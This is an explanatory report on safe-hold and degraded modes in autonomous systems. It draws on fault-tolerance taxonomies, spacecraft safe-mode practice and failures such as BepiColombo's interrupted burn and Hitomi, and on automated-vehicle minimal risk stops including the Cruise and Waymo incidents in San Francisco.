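# Safe-hold and degraded modes in autonomous systems: how to pause without losing protection

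## What is a safe hold, and how does it differ from switching off?

A safe hold is a restricted state that an autonomous system enters, on its own or on command, when it detects a fault or meets a situation it cannot handle. The system stops its normal work and waits for recovery. Spacecraft engineers call this safe mode. A driverless car that has pulled onto the hard shoulder and an AI agent halted halfway through a task are in a similar position. Such systems can still cause or suffer harm while they wait.

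Switching off is the simplest hold, and sometimes a good one. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which can simply be turned off when it fails. A driverless vehicle in motion may have to slow down gradually and send out warnings, both of which require power. For spacecraft, switching off is close to forbidden, because nobody is there to turn them back on. NASA's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) lists two things to avoid, among others: a craft that can power down fully and a craft that can turn off its own command receiver.

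### Safe states, and four ways to fail

Whether "off" is good enough depends on what counts as safe, and engineers have used the word loosely. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, define a safe state as one in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and "unreasonable" implies a threshold above which people no longer accept it. So a system can be in a safe state while it still poses some risk, and it doesn't have to be stopped. A car with no faults that is driving normally is in a safe state too.

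The meaning of "safe" also depends on whose harm is included. ISO 26262, the car standard that Stolte and colleagues build on, covers only injury to people. A safe hold on an uncrewed spacecraft mostly protects the spacecraft. This report uses "safe" in a wider sense that includes harm to the system, its users and third parties.

A system in a degraded mode keeps working with reduced performance or fewer functions, whereas a system in a safe hold has stopped. Protective functions, such as collision avoidance, cooling, alarms, logging and intrusion detection, detect or prevent harm. A trip is the event that puts a system into a safe hold, and a spurious trip is one that occurs without a real fault.

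Stolte and colleagues wrote their taxonomy because many papers on automated driving used "fail-operational" or "fail-safe" without defining them, and the published definitions conflicted. Some authors required a fail-operational system to keep its full performance after a fault, while others required only a minimal level of service. The taxonomy sorts cases by four criteria, applied in order: whether a fault is present, whether the system can maintain a safe state despite it, whether the system still provides its specified function, and how well it does so.

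In their notation, *f* is a combination of simultaneous faults. The operability *o*(*f*) is 1 if the system is in a safe state and does its job, 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer does its job, and −1 if it is not in a safe state. They also compare the available performance *p*ₐ(*f*) with the nominal performance *p*ₙₒₘ, the level expected of a fault-free system.

| Regime | Condition | In words |
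|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o*(*f*) = 1 and *p*ₐ(*f*) ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ | carries on at normal performance or better |
| Fail-degraded | *o*(*f*) = 1 and *p*ₐ(*f*) < *p*ₙₒₘ | carries on, less well, and stays safe |
| Fail-safe | *o*(*f*) = 0 | gives up the task and moves to a defined safe condition |
| Fail-unsafe | *o*(*f*) = −1 | cannot maintain a safe state |

The limp-home mode of a combustion engine, which lets a driver finish the trip at reduced speed, is an example of fail-degraded behaviour. A safe hold is classed as fail-safe, if it works.

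That proviso matters because the labels apply to a combination of faults, not to a machine as a whole. Car engineers often assume that only one fault occurs at a time. But a system can be fail-safe for every single fault and fail-unsafe for some pair of them, and one uncovered combination means the label no longer holds for the entire system. Stolte and colleagues acknowledge that knowing all the combinations is very hard, that no one has yet validated their definitions in series development, and that dividing the problems of a real, complex system into separate faults may not be practical. Designers can use the taxonomy to state precisely what they claim about a system, but not to show that the claim is true.

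The labels also depend on whether they describe a component or the whole system. Stolte and colleagues describe an electronic steering system with two motors, A and B, which push on the same steering rack. Motor A develops a fault and stops applying torque. Motor A by itself is fail-safe because it has stopped its job in a defined condition. If motor B can supply the full nominal torque alone, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B is weaker but still strong enough for safe driving, the steering is fail-degraded. If B is too weak even for that, the same fault in A leaves the car fail-unsafe. Switching off a component is therefore safe only if the rest of the system can cope without it.

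Their other example is the opposite case. An automated car has its normal driving software and an emergency stop system called Safe Halt, a simpler backup controller that takes over to bring the car to a hold. While the normal software is working properly, it keeps supplying an emergency path and a maximum speed along it. When that software fails badly, Safe Halt follows the path and adjusts the speed to obstacles that a separate perception system detects. The car is then fail-safe even though its driving software is fail-unsafe. This works only if the component that switches between the two controllers is fail-operational, meaning that it keeps running after a fault.

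Stolte and colleagues distinguish a safe state from a minimal risk condition, though the car industry often treats the two as equivalent. A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped condition an automated vehicle is brought to when it cannot finish its trip. A draft of ISO 21448 equated it with a safe state. Stolte and colleagues object that a minimal risk condition is whatever condition the vehicle's safety mechanisms produce, and its risk may still be above the accepted threshold. "Minimal" means the least risk available, which can still be high. If the two terms meant the same thing, every such stop would count as safe by definition, without any check of its actual risk.

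In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) keep the distinction between a safe hold and switching off for remotely driven cars. An earlier simulation by several of them supports it. In that simulation, a car lost its radio link and braked in a straight line on an urban road with another vehicle behind it. They judged this fallback unsafe under their assumptions.

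### The parts of a hold

A hold has a trigger, a transition, a held state and an exit. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides a template for holds in computer security. Its one-sentence entry on safe mode leaves most of the work to each organisation, which must specify the conditions that trigger the mode and the restrictions that then apply. The catalogue names military operations, civilian space operations, nuclear power plants and air traffic control as candidates for a safe mode.

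The trigger can be automatic or manual. A common automatic trigger is the watchdog, a timer that sets off a response unless the watched component keeps resetting it. If a program crashes, it stops resetting the timer, which then runs out and trips the system. Watchdogs are attractive because they don't need to diagnose what went wrong.

The transition from normal work to the held state takes time, and it uses brakes, thrusters, valves or software that the fault may have damaged. People tend to forget this transition when they picture a machine that "just stops".

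NASA specifies that every spacecraft should have an emergency control mode, or safe hold, that is thermally safe and power-positive, meaning that the craft takes in more power than it uses. The fault that triggered the hold must not be able to compromise it. The hold should also use the minimum hardware needed to maintain a safe attitude, which is the craft's orientation in space. Complexity usually makes a safe hold less robust, because each extra part is one that an existing fault may already have broken.

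Leaving a safe hold needs as much design as entering it. Stolte and colleagues cite two textbooks on automotive electronics in which a fail-safe system must stay in its safe state until some further measure, such as an external reset, releases it. Otherwise a machine with an intermittent fault could enter and leave its hold repeatedly. For the return to full operation, NIST has operators remove the temporary arrangements, re-establish continuous monitoring and, where the rules require it, reauthorise the system. Under another NIST control, *SC-24 Fail in Known State*, the system should also preserve information about its state at the moment of failure, so that the restart causes less disruption.

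This suggests sorting a system's functions into three kinds. The first is the task the system is for, such as taking pictures or delivering pallets. The second is protection from harm. The third is what makes recovery possible: power, communication, and the ability to receive and carry out commands. A safe hold stops only the task, whereas switching off stops all three.

Keeping protection running does not always mean keeping the usual mechanism. NIST lets organisations substitute weaker security mechanisms for critical functions when the main ones are unavailable or compromised; its example is handing one-time pads to senior staff whose login tokens an attacker has compromised. Low power is a particular danger. A requirement in SPARTA's *Complete compromise or corruption of running state*, part of a catalogue of threats to spacecraft, is that a craft's cryptographic and security mechanisms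 must not slip into an insecure configuration when the voltage sags, because an attacker could exploit that moment. (Whether a broken security control should let everything through or block everything, that is, fail open or fail closed, is a dispute of its own.)

Task functions and protective functions are harder to separate in hardware than on paper because they can share components. The motors that point a satellite's telescope at a star also point its solar panels at the sun, which keeps the craft powered. A designer therefore has to decide which uses of a component may stop, not just which components to switch off.

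### A robot on a ramp

The choice between a safe hold and switching off can matter a great deal. Suppose a 400-kilogram warehouse robot is driving forwards down a 5-degree ramp at 1 metre per second, carrying a 600-kilogram load raised high, when its main laser scanner stops working.

The scanner normally delivers ten pictures a second, and each one resets a watchdog timer. If no picture arrives for 0.3 seconds, the timer trips, by which point the robot has travelled 30 centimetres without a new picture. The timer detects only missing pictures, so if the scanner kept sending the same old picture, the timer would keep resetting and the robot would keep driving.

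If the designer has chosen to cut all power, what happens next depends on the brakes. If they need current to clamp, the one-tonne robot rolls down the ramp. Ignoring friction, it accelerates at about 0.85 metres per second squared and reaches about 3 metres per second, a jogging pace, after five metres. If springs clamp the brakes when the current fails, the robot stops, perhaps too abruptly. Suppose the load is raised and the combined centre of mass is 1.2 metres above the ramp and 0.4 metres behind the front wheels. Braking harder than about 2.4 metres per second squared would then tip the robot forward. With either type of brake, the warning light and radio also lose power.

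Freezing with the brakes on works better. The robot keeps its power, slows gently at 1 metre per second squared, stops within another half metre and clamps its brakes, without rolling or tipping. But a 600-kilogram load is still hanging in the air on a slope, in a passage that people and other robots use. If the lift relies on a powered motor to hold the load, the hold lasts only as long as the battery. Little can go wrong in the first minute, but the risk is greater if the robot is left there overnight.

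The designer could also have the robot lower the load before it settles into the hold. Lowering the load by one metre removes about 5.9 kilojoules of stored energy and halves the height of the centre of mass, so the robot would withstand a jolt of about 5.7 metres per second squared before tipping. However, the forks would be moving while the scanner that could detect a foot underneath them isn't working. At 10 centimetres per second the descent takes ten seconds, so the robot should brake first, or it will travel ten metres without the scanner. Lowering therefore makes the transition more dangerous but the wait safer. If a technician is two minutes away, freezing is probably the better choice. For a hold that may last until morning, lowering is better, as long as some simpler sensor, such as a contact strip under the forks, still works.

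While the robot is holding, it pauses deliveries and route planning. The brakes, lift lock, contact strip, warning light and log stay on for protection, and the battery supply, radio and command receiver stay on for recovery. The robot can begin to leave the hold once the technician has replaced the scanner, checked that its pictures make sense and walked the ramp. It then receives a release command, and its drive motors must take up the pull of the slope before the brakes let go. A saved record of the load's weight and height leaves the technician with less to guess.

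In the terms of Stolte and colleagues, the robot with the dead scanner is fail-unsafe if it rolls away and fail-safe if it brakes and holds at an acceptable risk. With a short-range backup sensor, it could instead creep to the foot of the ramp and park on the flat, which would be fail-degraded and might well be better than any stop on the slope. A full second scanner would make it fail-operational. The same fault leads to different outcomes because different functions survive it, and because holding on a ramp for ten minutes carries a different risk from holding there for ten hours. Designers of spacecraft, reactors and AI agents also have to decide which functions may stop and for how long.

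## What stays on in a spacecraft's safe mode, and when does safe mode endanger the mission?

Safe mode has to keep a spacecraft alive without help until people on the ground notice the problem, work out what happened and send new commands. The craft may be out of radio contact, and at Mars or Saturn a signal takes minutes or hours to arrive.

NASA's *Initialization*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, collects rules for safe mode from several NASA centres. The fullest definition, from Ames Research Center, requires a stable temperature, a positive power balance and a stable orientation. The craft must also be able to receive commands, transmit a signal and stay healthy without urgent commands from the ground. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions, has a similar rule. JPL's minimum signal is a bare radio carrier, a tone with no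 data on it, which can be intermittent as long as the ground can predict when to listen for it.

JPL also sets how long a spacecraft must be able to stay in safe mode without help from the ground. This depends on the mission but is typically 14 days, so that one missed slot on a ground antenna doesn't become an emergency. An older JPL practice, NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995), uses the same two-week period to decide which fault responses to automate. Engineers automate a response only if the fault needs action within two weeks or the ground could not practically respond, and leave the rest to controllers.

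JPL requires fault detection to keep running in safe mode, because an operator's mistake may have put the craft there. In that case the hardware is still healthy, and the craft should still be able to survive one real fault while it waits.

### Entering safe mode, step by step

The spacecraft first stops its stored sequence, the timed list of commands it was working through. It then turns off equipment it does not need to survive, including its science instruments. If low voltage triggered safe mode, the power hardware itself turns off this equipment once the voltage has stayed below a limit for a set time, and alerts the command computer. Critical memories stay powered throughout.

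A spacecraft in safe mode keeps its heaters, command receiver, transmitter, attitude control and fault monitors on. If it can't support all of them at once, NASA's 1995 practice is to protect the hardware first, the uplink (the radio path from Earth to the craft) second and the downlink third. Putting the uplink before the downlink makes sense because controllers may be able to repair a craft that can't transmit, but not one that can't receive.

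Next the craft has to find the Sun. Most craft have coarse Sun sensors, which are small light-sensitive cells on several faces, and the differences between their currents give a rough direction. If no cell is lit, the craft turns slowly until one is. It then swings its solar panels towards the light and uses spinning wheels or small thrusters to hold that position. This method needs no star map or accurate clock. The craft must also keep some parts facing away from the Sun, because sunlight can damage a telescope pointed straight at it or heat the radiators that cool the craft.

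The spacecraft then restores contact, often through an antenna with a broad beam, which carries little data but doesn't need careful aim. Some craft also turn slowly about the line to the Sun, so that the beam sweeps past Earth at regular intervals. This is consistent with JPL's wording about a predictable signal.

If the computer is the problem, it restarts, but a restart only helps if it clears the fault. NASA therefore wants each further attempt to rely less on data saved earlier, which includes the spacecraft's orientation, the time, the list of working devices and the file directory. The last step is a minimal start-up from a fully known and tested configuration. Some missions have carried a separate version of the flight software that could run without a file system.

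After the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter launched, NASA engineers discovered that a solar flare could corrupt all the redundant copies of its file system at once, because the copies were identical. The danger was greatest during aerobraking, when the orbiter repeatedly dipped into the Martian atmosphere to lower its orbit. If the files had been corrupted then and the orbiter had needed them to enter safe mode, the mission could have failed.

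On 30 October 2026, after 25 radio pings went missing over about 100 seconds, the Perseverance rover on Mars swapped to its backup radio and entered safe mode. Staying safe was easier for it than for an orbiter, because the ground holds it steady and its nuclear power source works in any orientation. The radio was the critical part. The 1995 practice requires that a backup unit can turn on and take over without a command from Earth, because a spacecraft with a dead receiver could not receive the command to switch to the backup.

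A spacecraft can enter safe mode without a fault. BepiColombo, a joint Mercury mission of the European Space Agency (ESA) and its Japanese counterpart JAXA, travelled as a stack of two science orbiters and a propulsion module. When the propulsion module separated in September 2026, the rest of the stack entered safe mode, adjusted its attitude, reconfigured itself and only then reported to Earth, according to ESA's *BepiColombo begins Mercury arrival with MTM separation success*. Controllers waited nearly two hours for confirmation.

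To recover the craft, controllers use its telemetry and stored event log to diagnose the fault, choose between main and backup units, and bring the equipment back into service. Under the 1995 practice, the telemetry has to show which monitors tripped, which responses ran and what is now switched on. The log should be time-stamped, and the fault response should not be able to overwrite it. The craft should not resume a cancelled sequence by itself.

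### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Safe mode works because a spacecraft can usually do nothing for two weeks without harm. Orbit insertion is an exception because a spacecraft arriving at a planet has to brake near its closest approach, and if it doesn't brake enough, it flies past.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose a craft approaches with speed *v*∞ relative to the planet while it is still far away. By the time it reaches its closest point, gravity has sped it up to *v*ₚ, where

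*v*ₚ² = *v*ₑ² + *v*∞²

and *v*ₑ is the escape speed at that point. So *v*ₚ is always greater than the escape speed. The craft has to shed all of the excess before the planet holds it at all, and then some more to reach a useful orbit. A burn that ends early can leave it with nothing.

Engineers call such an event critical, and the commands that carry it out a critical sequence. NASA's 1995 practice reverses the usual priorities until the event is over. The fault response must first ensure that the event is completed, and the spacecraft's safety comes second. Normally, a fault response triggered by a false alarm must not endanger the spacecraft or the mission. For critical events, the practice relaxes this requirement to a goal, which implies that a false alarm during one can be disastrous.

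Designers therefore make the sequence hard to stop. They can disable some monitors while it runs, or require independent sensors to agree before anything cancels the burn. They can also design the sequence to continue after a restart. A craft with a single computer may have to reboot in the middle of the burn, which NASA calls a worst case. A craft with several computers can ignore one that fails and continue with the others.

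The 1995 practice lists Cassini among the missions that used it. In 2004 Cassini had to brake for 96 minutes to enter orbit around Saturn. A radio signal took 84 minutes to reach Earth, so controllers could not have sent help in time. Engineers had given the spacecraft a second main engine and a critical sequence to control the burn. If the first engine stopped, the sequence would switch to the second and finish the burn, rather than wait for instructions as an ordinary fault response would.

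A spacecraft that keeps operating through a fault may damage itself, and some of the alarms it ignores may be genuine. These risks are acceptable only because stopping would lose the mission anyway. Mission planners can instead choose a trajectory on which the mission would survive a stop, as BepiColombo's planners did.

### BepiColombo's interrupted burn

BepiColombo reached Mercury on 21 November 2026, after eight years of travel. At 18:24 UTC, 635 kilometres above the surface, it began firing four thrusters for a planned burn of about 37 minutes. It had to turn its antenna away from Earth to point the thrusters, so the controllers in Darmstadt expected to lose its signal. The signal came back too early, which was the first sign of trouble, according to *BepiColombo reaches Mercury orbit after thruster burn cut short by software glitch*, a condensed news report from Head Topics.

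The craft was in safe mode, healthy and communicating with Earth, but nobody knew where it was going. Ignacio Tanco, who heads ESA's operations in the inner solar system, said the immediate worry was whether it was in orbit around Mercury or had flown past. According to CBS News' *Spacecraft overcomes glitch to reach Mercury's orbit after 8-year journey*, the teams confirmed capture about six hours after the burn began. The craft had achieved about 77% of the planned change in speed.

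The 23 November entry in ESA's *Latest updates* (2026) attributes the early end of the burn to a software glitch. CBS News, citing ESA, adds that the problem involved attitude guidance and thruster control and that the investigation was continuing. Head Topics gives the most detailed account, reporting that a timing mismatch between the guidance software and the thruster controls produced an abnormally strong command, which interrupted the burn.

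News reports disagree about the order of events. CBS reported that the interruption of the burn put the craft into safe mode, while LBC's *Eight-year mission to Mercury 'on track' despite spacecraft software glitch* reported that entering safe mode interrupted the burn. If LBC is right, the protective response itself cut the braking short. Either way, the craft was able to abandon an orbit insertion, which JPL's practice is to avoid.

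The Head Topics report includes two figures that ESA's entry of 23 November does not. The first, a burn time of 28 minutes, fits well with the published change in speed, since 77 per cent of 37 minutes is 28.5 minutes. The second is a one-in-six chance of the glitch occurring, which the report says ESA calculated later. No other published number confirms it, and it seems inconsistent with the same report's description of the mismatch as unlikely.

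If the one-in-six figure is right, it would be hard to dismiss the glitch as bad luck, and later burns could be interrupted too. ESA's *Training while flying* describes the insertion as a sequence of 16 burns that runs until March 2027, and this was the first. If each of the other 15 carried an independent one-in-six risk, the chance of at least one more interruption would be 1 − (5/6)¹⁵, or about 94%. The true risk is probably lower, because the odds for one burn may not apply to another and ESA is working on countermeasures.

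Mercury's gravity captured the craft because it arrived slowly. Years before launch, *Low-Thrust Approach and Gravitational Capture at Mercury*, by Jehn, Campagnola and colleagues, described an approach that doesn't depend on a single engine burn. The craft passes near L1, the point between Mercury and the Sun where the pulls on it balance. The Sun's gravity then helps steer it into a very long, loose orbit around Mercury before any engine fires, which is called weak capture. In this design, the craft passes 400 kilometres above the surface at 3.908 kilometres per second, slightly below the escape speed there of about 3.939. Because the craft is already in orbit when braking begins, every second of braking tightens that orbit.

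The table uses BepiColombo's figures to show how much this helped. It compares speeds at 635 kilometres and treats each burn as an instant change in speed at that height. The last row describes a hypothetical craft that approaches at 2 kilometres per second, aims for the same 58-hour orbit and also loses the last 23% of its braking.

| Case | Speed at closest approach | Compared with escape speed (3.786 km/s) |
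|---|---|---|
| Planned 58-hour orbit | 3.684 km/s | 102 m/s below |
| Achieved 75-hour orbit | 3.700 km/s | 86 m/s below |
| Fast arrival, 77% of its burn | 3.821 km/s | 36 m/s above |

The fast craft would have left Mercury permanently, or at least for a long time. BepiColombo ended up in a 75-hour orbit instead of a 58-hour one, which Tanco called "inconvenient, but not terrible". By Kepler's third law, the longer orbit reaches about 10,800 kilometres further out, close to the 10,000 he gave.

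Weak capture also gives a craft time after a burn that fails completely. Jehn and colleagues simulated such a failure and found that the craft would circle Mercury five times before escaping. The first good chance to try again came after 11.4 days and needed a correction of only 1 metre per second. This hold lasts only weeks, however, because the orbit drifts and its lowest point loses altitude. Unless controllers intervened, that point would reach the surface by the fifth pass after the failed burn.

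These numbers come from a design for a 2012 launch, so they don't exactly describe the 2026 flight, but the general picture is still accurate. In Clubic's *BepiColombo a écourté son freinage mais orbite autour de Mercure*, ESA's flight dynamics manager Frank Budnik says that weak capture holds the craft for several orbits, but only temporarily. Tanco was more pessimistic about a miss, saying that if the craft had gone back into orbit around the Sun, a second attempt would have used so much fuel that a good science orbit would have been hard to reach. The low-fuel retries in the study apply only while the craft is still orbiting Mercury.

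Splitting the braking into many burns helped too. One burn of several hours would have wasted fuel, because the craft would have moved away from Mercury while its engines were still running. The team can also measure the orbit after each short burn and recalculate the next. ESA says it has adapted the remaining burns to the new orbit without adding any.

However, the faulty software is still on board. Crónica's *BepiColombo afronta una fase clave en su misión de exploración de Mercurio* (2026) reports from a London briefing on 27 November that Tanco's team first considered a patch. A patch needs several rounds of checks and a restart of the onboard computer, and the two science orbiters were due to separate on 9 December. The team chose to work around the problem and reconsider the patch after the separation. That is a reasonable risk, but it means carrying out a delicate operation with a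 known defect and, according to Head Topics, less margin for further trouble.

Engineers could simulate the glitch, but the team had not used it in training for the insertion. ESA had spent five months running rehearsals with deliberately introduced problems. No rehearsal campaign covers every fault, which is a strong argument for BepiColombo's forgiving trajectory. That trajectory protected the mission from this one.

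### Safe modes that failed

BepiColombo's safe mode protected the spacecraft well, though it may have helped end the burn. On some other missions, the safe mode itself was defective.

Lewis, a small NASA satellite, was lost within days of its launch in 1997. It drifted into a spin that turned its solar panels edge-on to the Sun, and its batteries ran down. According to NASA, the investigation board blamed a technically flawed safe mode in the attitude control system and an operations team that relied on that unproven mode and did not monitor the craft closely enough. A safe mode should give operators time to respond, but by relying on this one, the team came to believe they had time when they did not.

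NASA's investigators traced the loss of Mars Global Surveyor in November 2006 to a mistake in commands that staff had sent about five months earlier. After a routine adjustment of its solar panels, the orbiter reported a series of alarms and then that it had stabilised. It turned to a stable orientation that exposed one of its batteries to direct sunlight. The battery overheated, and eventually both batteries ran flat. The antenna was also pointing the wrong way, so controllers received no warning of the overheating. The programmed safety response did not check that the new orientation was thermally safe.

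Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray observatory, broke apart in March 2016, about five weeks after launch. Its attitude software wrongly calculated that the satellite was rotating. The reaction wheels, which turn a satellite by spinning the other way, acted to counter this rotation and set the satellite spinning. When the wheels could not control the satellite, it went into a safe hold that used thrusters. But staff had uploaded a wrong thruster setting some weeks before, and nobody had noticed. The thrusters made the satellite spin faster until its solar panels and other parts broke off. If the satellite had shut off its thrusters instead, it might have kept its solar panels, though it would still have been spinning and short of power.

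Safe mode can protect a spacecraft only if the spacecraft can enter it. ESA's two Proba-3 satellites fly in formation to observe the Sun's outer atmosphere, and in February 2026 an anomaly prevented one of them from entering safe mode.

Operator errors contributed to the losses of Mars Global Surveyor and Hitomi, and in both cases the error had no effect until the craft needed the data. The 1995 practice explicitly does not require protection against operator errors or, usually, design errors. This exemption keeps fault protection simple, but it leaves craft exposed to such losses. JPL's later rule partly addresses this by requiring that a craft still tolerate a fault after an operational mistake has sent it into safe mode. The rule would not have saved Hitomi, because its safe hold depended on the mistaken settings. To prevent that kind of failure, engineers need to test the exact settings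 that safe mode will use, and retest them whenever somebody changes one. Attackers can also exploit safe mode.

These cases don't give a failure rate, because agencies convene inquiries when they lose a spacecraft but record a successful safe mode in a few lines of a mission log. The failures do show the need to check settings and sensors that safe mode shares with normal operation, and parts of safe mode that have never run in flight.

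### Can a satellite in safe mode avoid a collision?

A satellite in safe mode usually can't avoid a collision on its own. None of the conditions in NASA's definition of a safe state concerns other objects in orbit, so a satellite can meet them all while on course to hit one.

Ground radars and telescopes track a satellite whether or not it is working, so analysts can mostly still detect close approaches and warn its operator. But a satellite in safe mode loses the ability to move out of the way. Entering safe mode cancels the stored command sequence, including any avoidance burn in it, and if the satellite is merely facing the Sun, its orientation estimate may be too imprecise for it to fire its engine in a chosen direction. The operator has to recover at least the attitude control and propulsion first, which may be possible with a few days' warning but may not be with only a few hours'.

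Safe mode can also make collision warnings less reliable. Thrusters that turn a satellite are rarely perfectly balanced, so they also change its orbit slightly. For BepiColombo's approach to Mercury, Jehn and colleagues allowed for a safe-mode entry leaving a net velocity change of 0.5 metres per second in an unknown direction. The same change along the direction of travel would put a satellite in low Earth orbit about 130 kilometres from its predicted position a day later. Trackers would need new measurements to tell whether a close approach was still expected. Satellites that turn with wheels and magnetic coils avoid this problem because neither changes the orbit.

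If the other object is a working satellite, its operator can move it instead, provided that the two operators are in contact. If it is debris, the only remedy is to get the first spacecraft out of safe mode in time.

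## When is a stopped car a hazard?

When an automated car stops itself, other road users have to steer around it or wait behind it, whereas a spacecraft in safe mode usually has empty space around it. Whether the car's stop is safe depends on where it is, how long it stays there and how many other cars have stopped at the same time.

### How an automated car brings itself to a stop

Engineers call the stopping procedure a minimal risk manoeuvre, and it ends in a minimal risk condition. The international standard ISO 23793-1 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2024) divides these manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder.

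The simplest type is the straight stop. The car brakes without steering to follow its lane, so on a bend it could end up in the next lane. In an in-lane stop, the car also steers to stay between the lane markings. To leave the lane for the shoulder, it has to detect what is beside and behind it, which takes more working sensors. The standard allows a car to change from one type to another partway through, for instance if it loses a side sensor on its way to the shoulder.

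The aim is to stop as safely as possible, even if that takes longer. A car may break traffic rules to do so, for example by stopping in a lane. Once the manoeuvre has started, the driving system can't return to normal driving automatically.

ISO takes its definition of the minimal risk condition from SAE J3016, the document in which the engineering association SAE International defines its levels of driving automation. Under that definition, a vehicle stops to reduce "the risk of a crash". The definition mentions no other harm, so a robotaxi that is blocking an ambulance can fully meet it.

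ISO does not count a temporary stop as a minimal risk manoeuvre as long as the car is still within the conditions it was designed for. A robotaxi that stops at a junction to get advice from a remote assistant may therefore count as still driving, and the requirements for the manoeuvre may not apply to it, even though it is standing in the road like a broken-down car.

### Some places to stop are better than others

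Stolte and colleagues objected that "minimal" risk can still be high. Several authors have responded by ranking the places where a car might stop. A proposal published by the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School runs from an active lane, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a parking lot or the front of a hospital emergency department. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, also argue for a hierarchy, because a car with a fault may not be able to reach the best stopping place.

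Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, take from that work three things that decide whether such stops are acceptable: how often cars make them, how risky the position is and how quickly somebody resolves the situation. A simple way to combine the three is to multiply them. If a fleet makes *N* stops a day, each lasting *T* hours on average, in places where a stopped car causes *r* expected injuries an hour, then

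expected injuries per day = *N* × *r* × *T*

Under the formula, clearing stopped cars twice as fast reduces the risk as much as having them stop in places that are half as dangerous. This assumes that one car's stop doesn't affect another's.

Kröger and Brettin compare four stopping places from the point of view of a remote operator who has to decide what the car does next.

| Where the car stands | Risk of staying | What the operator should consider |
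|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | usually not considered safe, because other traffic is so much faster | rejoining traffic or limping to the shoulder, urgently |
| Motorway hard shoulder | usually the lowest on a motorway, but possibly still too high | staying, limping to an exit or rejoining fast traffic |
| Urban or rural lane | lower than in a motorway lane | moving aside if the fault allows it |
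| Urban or rural shoulder | close to acceptable | staying while somebody arranges recovery |

This ranking is expert judgement. Kröger and Brettin say that their risk levels are only illustrative, and they worked through five of nearly 30 reasons for stopping in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight people. Their account of the operator's dilemma is more useful than the ranking. If the operator tries to move a car out of a motorway lane, the radio link may drop halfway, the faulty car may swerve into a faster lane, or other drivers may be surprised that it moves. Sometimes both staying and moving carry an unacceptable risk. Kröger and Brettin suggest that cars should perhaps not drive on roads where they could not stop with acceptable risk.

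Stanford CIS also distinguishes the *attainable* condition, the best stop the driving system can manage in its current state, from the *expected* one, the best stop a working system could manage with the same vehicle on the same road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the two are identical, because no driver could reach the shoulder. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may have to stop in its lane even though a working system would have reached the shoulder. The attainable condition then falls short of the expected one, so the system has failed.

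The distinction prevents a circular definition. At SAE's level 4, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, whereas at level 3 a person must be ready to take over. If any stop the system can manage counts as minimal risk, then a car that always halts in its lane is a level 4 car. The proposal does require a line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, and Stanford CIS admits that it is hard to draw. (Are the brakes part of the driving system?)

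Road builders can also provide better places to stop. Some English motorways have no permanent hard shoulder and instead have lay-bys called emergency areas. In 2020 the British government set their spacing at three-quarters of a mile where feasible and one mile at most. An emergency area helps only a car that can still reach it, and it has room for only a few vehicles. Kröger and Brettin, who otherwise deal only with private cars, warn that even an ordinary shoulder may not have enough space if several cars of a fleet need it at once.

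### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, it travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 miles an hour (11 kilometres an hour) before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

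According to Cruise's recall notice, issued the following month, the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to get out of traffic instead of staying where it was. An engineering review that Cruise commissioned found that a side camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not classify or track her.

The car was trying to move from a worse stopping place to a better one, as the rankings recommend. But the rankings cover only the places, not the drive between them. After a collision, a car that can't tell what it hit, or where a person it hit is now, should stay still even in a live lane. Cruise changed its software so that its cars would stay stopped after certain collisions.

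### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo programs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Some of the cars, however, sent requests for a human to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road while they waited for an answer.

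The most widely quoted figures come from a hearing held on 2 March 2026 by San Francisco's elected council, the Board of Supervisors. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood cited 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. The number came from Waymo's filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, and the company had earlier refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes. The stoppages therefore totaled at least 53 hours, though some of that time may have been spent in ordinary traffic jams.

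SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stoppages with the number of cars. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its robotaxis entered the outage zone between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once.

According to SFCTA's summary of the hearing, people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times, and the city's first responders handled at least two of those removals. The summary also reports that at least three cars directly hindered the emergency services. These cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

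The magazine Fast Company later studied hundreds of pages of records from public agencies in San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. According to a summary by GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site, the investigation repeats the figures of almost 1,600 stops and about 60 cars but traces them to the hearing, so it does not independently confirm them. It adds that emergency calls rose by 40 per cent, that six Waymos blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and that seven more closed off a road at Alamo Square.

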